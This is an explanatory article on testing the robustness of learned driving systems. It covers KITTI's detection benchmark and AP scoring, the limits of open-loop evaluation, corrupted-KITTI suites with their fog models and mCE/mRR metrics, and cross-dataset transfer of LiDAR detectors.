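# Testing the robustness of learned driving systems, from KITTI perception benchmarks to reinforcement-learning policies and real roads

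## What is tested, and why KITTI alone cannot test a driving policy

A learned driving system is software that does some or all of the driving with functions trained on data instead of written by hand. Robustness tests measure how well such a system keeps working when its inputs get worse, for example because of fog or a sticker designed to fool the software. Researchers test perception models, the networks that turn camera images or laser scans into objects, lanes or free space, by scoring them on recorded data, often from KITTI, a dataset from the German city of Karlsruhe. The policy, the learned function that picks the driving action, has to drive during the test, so researchers usually put it in a simulator. Both kinds of result are called robustness, but a good result of one kind does not guarantee a good result of the other.

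### Three designs

The traditional design is the modular pipeline. Perception finds the other road users, prediction estimates where they will go, planning picks a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), credits the pipeline with giving each module a clear objective and making failures fairly easy to trace. Its weaknesses are in the connections between modules. A perception team can raise a detection score that has little to do with planning, and the planner works from a summary that may lack something the sensors picked up.

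An end-to-end model is trained for the driving task itself and learns the whole mapping from sensor input to a driving action or planned path. An early example, PilotNet, learned to steer from camera images and human demonstrations. Later models such as UniAD still contain stages for detection, tracking and prediction, which their developers train to support planning. An end-to-end model can therefore have a perception stage for a tester to examine.

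In the third design, a policy learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving a numerical score for what happens. Reinforcement learning is more a training method than an architecture, and it can produce a whole end-to-end model or only the planning part of a pipeline. According to Guan and colleagues, it has played a smaller role in end-to-end driving than imitation of human drivers, and it helps most with interacting in traffic and recovering from the policy's own errors.

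One lane change is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A car is stuck behind a slow lorry on a two-lane motorway.

- The **state** is the full situation: where every vehicle is, how fast it moves, how slippery the road is.
- The **observation** is the part of it that the policy receives, which may be an image, a cloud of laser points or a list of nearby positions and speeds. A motorcycle hidden behind the lorry belongs to the state but not to the observation.
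- The **action** is what the policy chooses, here to stay in lane, to brake or to move left.
- The **reward** is a number that follows each step. Suppose that the designer gives 1 point for each second at the target speed, takes away 1 point for a lane change and takes away 100 for a collision, which also ends the episode.
- The **return** is the total reward over one episode, here 30 seconds of driving.
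- The **policy** is the function from observation to action, which training adjusts so as to raise the expected return.

A policy that stays behind the lorry collects nothing, while one that moves left after five seconds and then drives at the target speed collects 25 − 1 = 24. Suppose a sensor fault deletes a car in the left lane from the second policy's observation. The car is still there, so the state is unchanged, but the policy pulls out, hits it and ends with −101. A robustness test of a policy is meant to find this kind of event.

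### What KITTI contains

Geiger and his co-workers built KITTI to move computer vision out of the laboratory. They fitted a VW Passat station wagon with two grayscale and two colour cameras, a satellite and inertial navigation unit, and a Velodyne LiDAR, a rotating laser scanner that measures distance. *Vision meets Robotics* (Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, 2013) reports that the scanner has 64 beams, turns ten times a second, reaches 120 metres and collects about 1.3 million points a second. It triggers the cameras each time it faces forward, so the images and point cloud show nearly the same moment. The team recorded six hours of traffic in and around Karlsruhe, from motorways to the inner city.

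*Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun, 2012) introduced the KITTI benchmarks for stereo depth, optical flow (the motion of each pixel between frames), visual odometry (working out the car's own movement from its cameras) and 3D object detection. Object detection matters most here. Hired annotators drew 3D boxes around cars, pedestrians, cyclists and other objects in the laser points. The team then picked images for the detection benchmark with a rule that favoured many unobstructed objects facing in varied directions. The resulting images show busy, informative moments, which suit a detector but do not form a continuous drive.

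All the recordings were made in daytime on five days in 2011: 26, 28, 29 and 30 September and 3 October. The benchmark paper lists sunny and cloudy light among the dataset's difficulties, but its team removed badly lit scenes, such as tunnels, from the stereo and optical-flow sets. Geiger and colleagues listed night, tunnels, fog and rain as conditions to record in future. A score on unmodified KITTI therefore measures performance in daylight in early autumn around one city. A researcher who wants to test performance in fog has to add it artificially, as several teams have done in published corrupted versions of KITTI, or find other data.

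The detection benchmark has 7,481 training images and 7,518 test images, each with a matching point cloud. KITTI keeps the test labels private and offers no official validation set, so researchers make their own. *3D Object Proposals using Stereo Imagery for Accurate Object Class Detection* (2016) describes the usual split, which puts 3,712 of the labelled images into training and 3,769 into validation. No video sequence appears in both sets, which is important because neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical. A robustness study may need to score the same model dozens of times under different disturbances, but access to the test server is limited, as *Delving into Localization Errors for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2021) notes. It is more practical to run these tests on the validation images, whose labels anyone can download.

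KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, the official page of rules and rankings, sorts the labelled objects into three levels:

| Level | Minimum height in the image | Visibility | Maximum share cut off by the image edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 pixels | Fully visible | 15% |
| Moderate | 25 pixels | Partly occluded | 30% |
| Hard | 25 pixels | Difficult to see | 50% |

KITTI ranks detectors by their results at the moderate difficulty level. At the hard level, people failed to recognise about 2% of the boxes, so no detector can be expected to find them all.

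### How KITTI scores a detector

KITTI counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the labelled box by at least 70% for cars, or 50% for pedestrians and cyclists. The overlap is the intersection of the two boxes divided by their union (IoU). The 2D benchmark measures this overlap in the image and the 3D benchmark measures it in space, which is much harder for a system that has only a camera and must estimate the distance.

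If the predicted box for a 4-metre-long car has the right size and direction but is half a metre too far forward, the predicted and true boxes share 3.5 metres of length and together cover 4.5. The overlap is 3.5/4.5, or 78%, and the detection passes. With an error of one metre, the overlap is 3/5, or 60%, and the detection fails even though the detector has clearly found the car. The largest forward error that passes is about 70 centimetres for this car and about 27 centimetres for a pedestrian whose box is 80 centimetres long, even with the looser threshold for pedestrians.

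Average precision (AP) then combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the labelled objects that it has found. The evaluation script goes down the list of boxes from the most to the least confident and works out both as it goes. Then, at each of 40 recall levels (1/40, 2/40 and so on up to 1), it takes the best precision that the detector reaches at that recall or any higher one, and it averages the 40 values:

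AP = (1/40) × Σ max precision at recall ≥ r, for r = 1/40, 2/40, ..., 1

Suppose a test set has four cars. The detector returns four boxes, which in order of confidence are right, wrong, right and right. It misses one car.

| Boxes counted so far | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |

The first ten recall levels get a precision of 1. The next twenty get 0.75, because the detector still has 75% precision further down the list. The last ten get 0, because the detector never reaches them. AP is (10 + 15 + 0)/40, or 62.5%.

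Until October 2019 KITTI used 11 recall levels, starting at zero. Simonelli, Rota Bulò and colleagues (2019) showed in *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* that a single correct box was therefore enough to score 1/11, about 9%, on the whole dataset, more than several published single-camera methods had achieved. They proposed the 40 levels, and KITTI adopted them. Their detector scored 14.98% on moderate cars in 3D under the old rule and 7.60% under the new one, with the same boxes. A clean score from one paper is comparable with a corrupted score from another only if both use the same rule.

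AP also depends on confidence. When Simonelli and colleagues ranked the boxes by a 2D confidence value instead of their 3D one, AP fell from 7.60% to 3.72%. But AP does not depend on what the car is about to do. Missing a parked car across the street lowers AP as much as missing a car braking directly ahead, if both are in the same difficulty level. This is reasonable in a test of detectors, but it becomes a problem when somebody reads the score as a measure of safe driving.

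### Why a recording cannot score a policy

A detector's output for one frame does not affect the next frame. If it misses a cyclist in frame 100, frame 101 and its labels are still valid, and the test can continue.

Once a policy takes an action that differs from the human driver's, KITTI's recording no longer matches what the policy would see. KITTI's cameras took ten frames a second, and the car moved up to 2.8 metres between frames, or about 100 km/h. Suppose the human held that speed and the policy brakes at 5 m/s². After a tenth of a second the policy's car would be 2.5 centimetres behind the recorded one, which hardly matters. It would be 2.5 metres behind after one second and 10 metres behind after two, but the recording would still show the road from the human's position. If the policy moves left instead, the recording has no view from the left lane, and a driver coming up behind,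 who might have slowed down or honked, does not react.

An open-loop test runs the system on fixed recordings. In a closed-loop test, the system drives in a simulator or on a road, and each action changes the next input.

Open-loop tests of planners are still common because they are easy to run and anyone can repeat them. The usual measure is displacement error, the distance between the model's proposed path and the path the human drove. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, accepts these scores as a sign of how closely a model fits logged driving, but says they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover.

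Do planners with better open-loop scores at least tend to drive better? Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for planners that researchers had tested both ways. For seven of them they compared displacement error with a closed-loop driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions. UniAD had the smallest displacement error, 0.73, and the second-worst driving score, 37.72. Hydra-NeXt, with a larger error of 0.92, had the best, 65.89. The paper gives a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always goes with better driving. (The seven pairs in its own table work out at about −0.14, which makes the case against displacement error slightly stronger.)

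The same comparison also contains the best argument for using recordings. NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, checks whether a planned four-second path would hit anything, leave the road or fail to make progress. Its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score across eight planners. That correlation is strong, but the sample is small and Wang and colleagues compiled it from several papers. Some planners also ranked differently on the two tests. SafeDrive, the most careful planner in the group, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, where it was penalised for driving too slowly. The other cars in NAVSIM follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does. The comparison covers ordinary benchmark conditions, so it doesn't show whether the ranking would hold in fog or with a failing sensor.

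Results are less encouraging in harder situations. *LaWanle* (2026), a paper on why leading driving models fail at simple turns, cites a closed-loop test with 28 kinds of safety-critical events. The best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases, compared with 81% for a rule-based planner. Improvements in open-loop score did not reliably lead to better closed-loop results.

Some benchmarks make a recording more responsive by building a simulator from it, which goes well beyond replaying KITTI frames. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the simulator generates what the tested car sees from wherever it has driven, but the other vehicles follow real recorded paths and do not react to it. Other benchmarks reconstruct whole scenes from driving logs and render new views of them. *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of motorway work zones, includes both real recordings and scenes from CARLA, a widely used driving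 simulator, but closed-loop tests were possible only in CARLA. In those tests, one planner made more progress by driving aggressively and the other committed fewer infractions. Replay cannot show this trade-off because the log fixes the car's progress in advance.

Reinforcement learning needs a simulator for training as well as testing, because the policy learns from the consequences of its actions, including collisions. A driving log shows only the consequences of the action actually taken at each moment. But simulators have faults too. *LaWanle* leaves out CARLA benchmarks on the grounds that game-engine images and a small number of scripted scenes let a policy overfit to the simulator.

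A detector can be robust on KITTI without making the driving policy that uses it robust. Fog might make the detector miss many distant parked cars, which would lower its AP substantially without changing any driving decision. It might also make the detector miss one car in the lane ahead, which would barely lower AP but could change how the policy drives. Some policies receive a perfect list of positions and speeds from a simulator and have no camera for fog to affect. Their results can't be used to judge robustness to fog until somebody measures the errors fog would introduce into that list. To find out whether a policy is robust to perception errors, a tester has to feed it realistic ones and observe how it drives.

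### Three kinds of disturbance

A corruption is a disturbance that isn't designed to fool the model. *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) discusses changes in weather and light, sensor noise such as motion blur, and misalignment between sensors, for instance when a rough road shakes the camera out of line with the LiDAR. A typical test adds simulated fog to a Karlsruhe street scene. Collecting real bad-weather data on a large scale is very expensive, so most studies simulate the corruption at several fixed strengths and report an average.

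An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker computes to make a particular model fail. For example, the attacker might alter an image so that the detector misses the car ahead, without changing any pixel by more than 4 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale. This limit is the attacker's budget, written ε, and it must be stated with the norm used to measure it, which here is the largest change to any single pixel. Random noise of the same size would usually do far less harm. Because the test measures how badly the model can fail within the budget, not how often it will, its result should not be averaged with results for fog and blur.

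Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A detector trained on daytime data from Karlsruhe and used in an American city, with larger cars and wider roads, faces such a shift even if every sensor works perfectly. Strictly speaking, fog is also a distribution shift for a model trained without it, so the terms overlap.

A policy can also cause a distribution shift through its own actions. If it starts the lane change slightly late, it may end up close to the lane marking at an odd angle, a position the human drivers in its training data were almost never in. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong, and Guan and colleagues describe how such errors compound until the car leaves its route or hits something. To counter this, ChauffeurNet, a driving model that learns by imitation, was trained on drives with added artificial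 disturbances, so that it also saw how to recover.

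## Building and scoring corrupted versions of KITTI

To build a corrupted test set, researchers take KITTI's clean validation frames and simulate a disturbance, such as fog, in the sensor data at a few fixed strengths, called severity levels. They keep the original labels because fog doesn't change where objects are. They then take a detector trained only on clean data and score it on the clean frames and every corrupted copy. The scenes, labels and detector stay the same, so any drop in the score comes from the disturbance. Real recordings of fog isolate its effect less well because they usually also come from a different city and vehicle.

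In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues applied 24 corruptions at five severity levels to KITTI's 3,769 validation frames, making 120 corrupted copies of each frame. Four of the corruptions are weather: snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight. Nine are sensor faults, mostly noise and missing points. Two come from motion, eight change individual objects (for instance by deforming a car or deleting some of its points), and one misaligns the camera and the LiDAR. The team designed 27 corruptions but left out three that KITTI lacks the data to simulate.

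### How fog gets into a point cloud

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, a set of robustness tests for LiDAR models, use a fog simulator by Martin Hahner and co-workers that alters laser points one at a time. Each point has a position and an intensity p, the strength of the returning pulse. For an object at distance R, fog weakens the return to

p · exp(−2αR)

The attenuation coefficient α is the rate at which the fog weakens the light, and the 2 is there because the pulse travels to the object and back. With α = 0.02 per metre, 67% of the signal remains for an object at 10 metres and 14% for one at 50 metres. With α = 0.06, the highest value in Robo3D, about 0.25% remains at 50 metres.

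The droplets also reflect light themselves. The simulator works out the fog's strongest response as

p · (R²/β₀) · β · t

where β measures how strongly the fog scatters light back, β₀ describes how reflective the object is, and t is a received response that the simulator calculates separately. Multiplying by R² and dividing by β₀ takes the object's own distance and reflectivity back out of p, since the fog's reflection depends on neither.

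The simulator then keeps whichever response is larger. Suppose a car 50 metres away returns an intensity of 0.5 in clear air, which fog with α = 0.02 cuts to about 0.07. If the fog's own response is 0.05, the point stays on the car but becomes dimmer. If the fog's response is 0.1, the scanner would have registered the fog instead, so the simulator moves the point to where the fog reflected the pulse. The detector then receives one fewer point on the car and a false point in mid-air.

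Robo3D has three severity levels for fog, with β at 0.008, 0.05 and 0.2. Kong and colleagues draw α at random from six values between 0 and 0.06 regardless of level, so a "light" sample can weaken distant returns more than a "heavy" one.

The other faults need less physics:

- For beam loss, which happens when dust or insects cover part of the scanner, the simulator deletes every point from randomly chosen beams. The appendix lists 48, 32 and 16 as the numbers of beams to drop, out of 64. If the order runs from light to heavy, as it does for the other corruptions, these must be the numbers kept.
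- For crosstalk, in which a scanner picks up pulses from another car's scanner, the simulator takes a small random share of the points (0.6% to 1% on KITTI) and throws them a long way off.
- For incomplete echo, which dark paint can cause, it deletes 75%, 85% or 95% of the points on vehicles and bicycles. The labelled boxes stay, because the car is still on the road even if the scanner hardly registers it.

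### Five suites and one shared name

Several other groups have built suites of this kind. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies 25 LiDAR corruptions to KITTI at six severities, one of which is the clean data. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests detectors that combine camera and LiDAR on nuScenes, a larger dataset with six cameras covering the car's whole surroundings. The newest suite, *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026), is for cameras alone and starts from ten clips of about four seconds each, filmed from a car in Michigan in April 2026.

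| Suite | Clean data | Sensors | Corruptions | Levels | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo | LiDAR and camera | 27 (24 on KITTI) | 5 | 24 (11 on KITTI) |
| Robo3D | KITTI, SemanticKITTI, nuScenes, Waymo | LiDAR | 8 | 3 | 34 (7 on KITTI) |
| Li and colleagues | KITTI | LiDAR | 25 | 5, plus clean | 8 |
| MultiCorrupt | nuScenes | LiDAR and camera | 10 | 3 | 5 |
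| DRIVE-C | Own video | Camera | 12 | 5 | No detectors |

DRIVE-C has no labelled boxes, so testers can't calculate AP on it. They can still run a detector on a clean clip and its corrupted copy, which are aligned pixel for pixel, and count the objects it misses only in the corrupted one. The dataset also has a "sensor health" value for each clip, which Aher calculates from the severity level and a weight for each corruption. Aher presents the value's steady fall with severity as a sign that the measure works, but that fall follows from the formula. A network estimating the value from the video alone did poorly, with a correlation of 0.34.

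Dong and colleagues and Kong and colleagues both named their test set KITTI-C, and a score from one cannot stand next to a score from the other. Dong and colleagues' KITTI-C has 24 corruptions of camera and LiDAR data, and their main results are for cars at KITTI's moderate difficulty. Robo3D's KITTI-C has eight LiDAR corruptions and a mean AP that comes out lower even on clean data. SECOND, a LiDAR detector that three of the teams tested, shows how much the choice of suite matters. The percentages are the share of its clean score that it kept, averaged over severity levels:

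| Suite | Clean AP | AP in fog | AP in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 81.6 | 74.1 (91%) | 52.3 (64%) |
| Robo3D | 68.5 | 53.2 (78%) | 54.9 (80%) |
| Li and colleagues | 83.7 | 82.1 (98%) | 48.8 (58%) |

Li and colleagues report that fog does almost no damage and snow does severe damage, but in Robo3D the two do about equal damage. The clean scenes come from the same dataset, and Dong and colleagues used the same fog simulator as Robo3D. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from the settings, though differences in scoring and training may contribute.

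Advice about which detector to choose doesn't carry over reliably either. Of the seven detectors on Robo3D's KITTI-C, PointRCNN, which works on raw laser points, kept the largest share of its accuracy. In Li and colleagues' tests, it was not the most robust detector against any corruption. Dong and colleagues put it among their three most robust LiDAR detectors, with a loss of 13.61%, but the AP values in their table give a loss of 15.9%, which would put it fourth.

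### Two scores that can disagree

Robo3D summarises each model with two numbers. The first is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For one corruption, add up the model's errors at the three severity levels and divide by the errors of a baseline model on the same data:

CE = Σ(1 − accuracy) / Σ(1 − baseline accuracy)

The mCE is the average of this ratio over all corruptions, and lower is better. The mean resilience rate, or mRR, compares the model with itself instead:

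RR = average accuracy under the corruption / clean accuracy

Its average over all corruptions is the mRR, and higher is better. Accuracy here means AP for a detector. Suppose the baseline scores 40% under some corruption, so that its error is 60%:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | CE | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 52% | 48/60 = 0.80 | 52/80 = 0.65 |
| B | 62% | 49.6% | 50.4/60 = 0.84 | 49.6/62 = 0.80 |

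Model A scores better on CE, and model B scores better on RR. Someone choosing a detector for a foggy road should look at CE, because A makes fewer mistakes there. RR measures how much a model's performance changes in fog, which matters to an engineer who has tuned the rest of the car around the detector's clean performance. But a detector with 10% accuracy in all conditions gets a perfect RR, so RR alone can favor a poor detector.

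mCE and mRR can rank real detectors differently too. On Robo3D's KITTI-C, a version of the detector Part-A2 has the best mCE, 82.2%, while PointRCNN has the best mRR, 83.5%. Part-A2 loses more AP under corruption, falling from 76.3 to an average of 62.5, but it stays almost four points ahead of PointRCNN, which falls from 70.3 to 58.6.

Like the dataset names, the names of these scores are not standardised. Li and colleagues also report an "mCE", but theirs is the average number of AP points lost, with no baseline. Their eight detectors average 11.01, which is not comparable to an mCE of 82 in Robo3D. Dong and colleagues report the average AP under corruption and the relative drop from the clean score, so a drop of 14% in their results corresponds to a resilience of 86%. MultiCorrupt calls the resilience rate "resistance ability".

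### Which disturbances do the damage

The table shows three of the detectors from Dong and colleagues' KITTI-C. PV-RCNN uses only LiDAR, ImVoxelNet uses only a camera, and Focals Conv, a fusion model, uses both. The scores are AP for cars at moderate difficulty, averaged over the five severity levels.

| Corruption | PV-RCNN (LiDAR) | Focals Conv (fusion) | ImVoxelNet (camera) |
|---|---|---|---|
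| None | 84.39 | 85.88 | 11.49 |
| Snow | 52.35 | 34.77 | 0.22 |
| Rain | 51.58 | 41.30 | 1.24 |
| Fog | 79.47 | 44.55 | 1.34 |
| Strong sunlight | 79.91 | 80.97 | 10.08 |
| LiDAR crosstalk | 82.34 | 85.82 | – |
| Gaussian noise in LiDAR | 65.11 | 82.14 | – |
| Gaussian noise in camera | – | 80.97 | 2.43 |
| Fast-moving object | 54.60 | 49.14 | 5.93 |
| Camera motion blur | – | 81.08 | 4.19 |
| Shear (slanted objects) | 47.72 | 45.77 | 1.33 |
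| Camera and LiDAR out of line | – | 43.01 | – |
| Average over all applicable corruptions | 72.59 | 71.87 | 3.05 |

Combining a camera with LiDAR helps when only one of them is corrupted. Noise in the laser points lowers the score of PV-RCNN, which uses only LiDAR, by 19 points. It lowers the score of Focals Conv, a fusion model, by less than four, because that model still has a good image. But fog affects both sensors, and Focals Conv then does far worse than PV-RCNN. Focals Conv also fell behind the LiDAR-only models when Dong and colleagues added noise to both of its inputs at once.

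KITTI-C alone does not support one of the paper's main findings, that fusion models are more robust. The averages in the last row cover different corruptions for different models, because camera blur does not apply to a LiDAR-only model. Over the 19 corruptions applied to both models, the fusion model Focals Conv averages 71.3 and the LiDAR-only PV-RCNN averages 72.6, even though Focals Conv has the higher clean score. The evidence for fusion comes from nuScenes-C, the corrupted version of nuScenes, where the three fusion models kept 88% to 89% of their clean accuracy and the best LiDAR-only model, CenterPoint, kept 84%.

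How a model combines its sensors also affects its robustness. Beemelmanns and colleagues found that CMT was the most robust of their five fusion models, and they note that it was trained with one of the sensors missing at random. TransFusion looks for possible objects in the LiDAR points alone before it uses the images, and its performance dropped sharply whenever the LiDAR data were poor.

Camera-only models did worst in Dong and colleagues' tests, losing 62% to 73% of their AP on KITTI-C. But KITTI's strict overlap rule limits single-camera detectors to about 10 AP at most on clean data, so these losses are only a few points. The nuScenes results are more convincing because nuScenes accepts a detection if its centre is close enough to the object's. BEVFormer, which combines the views of six cameras, scored 41.65 there on clean data, but averaged 22.79 under corruption and only 5.73 in snow.

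Dong and colleagues also concluded that motion corruptions do more damage than any other group. On KITTI-C, however, a fast-moving object lowers PV-RCNN's score less than snow, rain or shear does. KITTI-C could not include the most damaging motion corruption, an error in the estimate of the car's own motion, because KITTI's detection data lack the position and time of each frame. A LiDAR takes time to complete a sweep, and the car moves meanwhile, so software uses this estimate to shift the points to where they would have been if the car had stood still. When the team added small errors to the estimate on nuScenes, CenterPoint's score fell from 59.28 to 11.02 and TransFusion's from 66.38 to 9.01.

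Weather shows the opposite pattern. Snow lowered PV-RCNN's score by 32 points on KITTI-C, but lowered CenterPoint's by only about three on nuScenes-C. Dong and colleagues think this is because the nuScenes models learned from real rain in their training data. If they are right, many of KITTI-C's weather results reflect KITTI's training data, which was recorded over five dry days in Karlsruhe, as much as the design of the detectors.

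### Choosing severities and weights

Severity levels are easy to mistake for a common scale. Li and colleagues published the average loss of AP at each of theirs:

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.05 | 1.22 | 4.94 |
| Rain | 27.11 | 25.44 | 27.08 |
| Snow | 26.86 | 45.82 | 67.48 |
| Shear | 3.99 | 37.54 | 77.67 |

The lightest snow does five times as much damage as the heaviest fog. Rain does the same damage at every level, which suggests that the amount of rain is not the cause. Li and colleagues propose that the false points from raindrops may be too sparse to matter, or that the many KITTI points with zero intensity may cause a fixed loss in the simulation regardless of rainfall. In either case, a tester can learn very little from this result about driving in heavier rain.

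The same team checked that its simulated weather resembled real weather. They trained classifiers to recognise scans from real snow and real fog, and the classifiers also recognised 97% of the simulated snow scans and 93% of the simulated fog scans. This is good evidence that the simulation corrupts scans in the right way, but not that a given severity level has the right strength or that a detector would lose the same amount of AP in real weather.

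If the strength of a corruption is given in physical units, a tester can compare it with weather records for the place where the car will drive, which isn't possible with a label such as "level 3". MultiCorrupt defines its fog by visibility (300, 150 and 50 metres) and its snow by approximate snowfall (5, 35 and 70 millimetres an hour). It also applies matching fog to the images and laser points of a foggy scene. DRIVE-C uses normalised strengths from 0.08, which is barely visible, to 0.75, but it stores the simulation settings for every clip so that others can reproduce them.

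All of these suites weight each corruption equally when averaging, so a model's score depends on how many separate corruptions the designers split each kind into. Nine of the 24 corruptions in Dong and colleagues' KITTI-C are random noise and only four are weather. If each of the benchmark's groups of corruptions counted equally instead, PV-RCNN's average would fall from 72.6 to 68.2 and Focals Conv's from 71.9 to 63.4. The gap between them would grow from less than one point to almost five, partly because the misalignment test, which applies only to fusion models, would make up a fifth of Focals Conv's score.

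Wet ground accounts for an eighth of the Robo3D result but has almost no effect on the detectors, which all keep about 100% of their clean AP or slightly more. This raises every detector's mRR and means that an eighth of the mCE only compares clean accuracy.

The weighting even decides one of Robo3D's best-known conclusions. Besides detectors, Kong and colleagues tested segmentation models, which label every laser point as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They found that some newer models beat the baseline, MinkUNet, on clean data but were less robust than it was, and they suspect that such models overfit to clean data. On SemanticKITTI-C, a corrupted set of KITTI scans with labelled points, the figures for three of them are as follows (an mCE above 100% is worse than the baseline):

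| Model | Clean score | mCE | Crosstalk CE | mCE without crosstalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinkUNet (baseline) | 62.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| WaffleIron | 66.0 | 109.5% | 186.1% | 98.6% |
| 2DPASS | 64.6 | 106.1% | 171.7% | 96.8% |
| GFNet | 63.0 | 108.7% | 198.9% | 95.8% |

The last column was recalculated from the published values. Without crosstalk, all three models are slightly more robust than the baseline. Crosstalk is a serious weakness for them, though. It displaces at most 1% of the points, yet it cuts GFNet's score from 63 to 17, while MinkUNet's only falls to 58. This specific fault does not show that newer models are fragile in general. On nuScenes, crosstalk has the opposite effect. The simulator displaces 3% to 12% of the points there, and MinkUNet drops from 76 to 27, while GFNet stays at 67 and finishes with a better mCE than the baseline.

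The right weights depend on the purpose. A company that wants to know how often its detector will fail would have to weight each corruption by how often it occurs on the company's routes, and none of the five suites includes such figures. Without them, the results for individual corruptions are more useful than the average. Those results mostly cover one problem at a time, whereas a winter drive can combine snow, a dirty lens and a slightly misaligned scanner.

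### Training on the test

Scores on Dong and colleagues' KITTI-C have risen sharply since they published it. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboDistill, a fusion detector that adds the Segment Anything Model (SAM) to Focals Conv. SAM is a large general-purpose image model trained on about 11 million images. RoboDistill also uses LiDAR depth to filter noise out of the image features, and during training it transfers what the image branch has learned to the LiDAR branch.

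| Corruption | Focals Conv | RoboFusion | RoboDistill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.88 | 88.04 | 88.11 |
| Snow | 34.77 | 85.29 | 85.50 |
| Rain | 41.30 | 86.48 | 86.81 |
| Fog | 44.55 | 85.53 | 85.82 |
| Fast-moving object | 49.14 | 49.30 | 53.22 |
| Shear | 45.77 | 55.42 | 61.32 |
| Camera and LiDAR out of line | 43.01 | 55.29 | 75.43 |

RoboDistill's scores average about 81.9 over the 24 corruptions of Dong and colleagues' KITTI-C, ten points more than Focals Conv's. Weather lowers its score by less than three points. The paper compares it on KITTI-C with only one other detector, the earlier RoboFusion, so it does not show that RoboDistill is the best detector of 2025 and 2026. One row of its results also needs an explanation, because it gives KITTI-C scores for errors in motion compensation, the corruption that Dong and colleagues could not simulate on KITTI, and all four values are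 identical to those for nuScenes-C.

A bigger problem with the weather scores is that RoboDistill's training included the same simulated rain as its test. Before training the detector, Song and colleagues adapted SAM to driving. They took images from KITTI and nuScenes, damaged them with Dong and colleagues' corruptions at all five severity levels, hid three quarters of each image and trained SAM to restore the clean original. With the ordinary SAM instead, AP in rain fell from 86.81 to 56.76. The adaptation made little difference where the detector was already strong. With missing laser points, for example, it raised the score from 84.55 to 85.33.

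Training on bad weather is sensible for a car that will drive in it, but it makes the test score harder to interpret. Song and colleagues set out to find how a detector can stay reliable in conditions it has not seen, and testing on corruptions used in training cannot show that. RoboDistill may have learned to cope with rain in general, or only with the way this simulator draws it. A tester could distinguish between these by training on some corruptions and testing on others, or by using a second simulator.

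When Kong and colleagues tried to make a segmentation model more robust, they avoided the problem by deleting random points during training instead of simulating any of their eight corruptions. They reasoned that the pattern of real damage is hard to predict. They also varied the size of the small cubes into which the model sorts the points. Together, these changes lowered the baseline's mCE from 100% to 96.1%. Other researchers had developed a third method, training on scenes stitched together from parts of different recordings, to raise accuracy on clean data. That method lowered the mCE to 86.0%, and combining all three lowered it to 83.2%.

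Detectors have been harder to improve in this way. Dong and colleagues found that several methods of varying the training data hardly helped. Li and colleagues tried both varied training data and a filter that removes stray points before detection, but corruption still lowered their detectors' AP by more than ten points.

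## Checking perception in other places, with other sensors and in real weather

Every frame in a corrupted KITTI set still shows the Karlsruhe area, recorded by one scanner on one Volkswagen. A detector could do well on every frame and still do badly in another city or with another scanner. To test for this, researchers train a detector on one dataset and evaluate it, unchanged, on another that a different team recorded elsewhere.

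### Swapping five datasets

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, converted five datasets to KITTI's format. Besides KITTI they used Argoverse (Miami and Pittsburgh), nuScenes (Boston and Singapore), Lyft (Palo Alto) and Waymo (Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco). They trained the LiDAR detector PointRCNN on each dataset and tested it on all five. Image resolution differs between the datasets, so they replaced KITTI's pixel heights with distances, and "moderate" here covers cars within 70 metres. The table gives 3D AP for these cars at the usual 70% overlap:

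| Trained on | KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 68.9 | 22.3 | 8.3 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Argoverse | 31.4 | 44.2 | 11.8 | 42.1 | 35.1 |
| nuScenes | 10.7 | 17.1 | 21.2 | 25.0 | 30.8 |
| Lyft | 34.3 | 35.3 | 12.3 | 65.5 | 53.2 |
| Waymo | 13.2 | 29.8 | 13.7 | 53.8 | 67.9 |

The detector trained on KITTI data from Karlsruhe scores 12.3 on Waymo, compared with 67.9 for the one trained on Waymo. Wang and colleagues concluded that KITTI-trained detectors transfer worst, although in this table the nuScenes-trained detector scores lower than the KITTI-trained one on both Argoverse and Lyft.

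The detectors mostly found the cars but drew inaccurate boxes around them. When the team lowered the required overlap between predicted and true boxes on KITTI to 40% or less, detectors trained on other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. Cars in KITTI have the smallest boxes of the five datasets and cars in Waymo the largest. The best-selling vehicle in the USA was a Ford pickup more than 5 metres long, while Germany's was the 4-metre Volkswagen Golf. A scanner registers only the sides of a car that face it, so the detector has to fill in the rest based on the cars in its training data.

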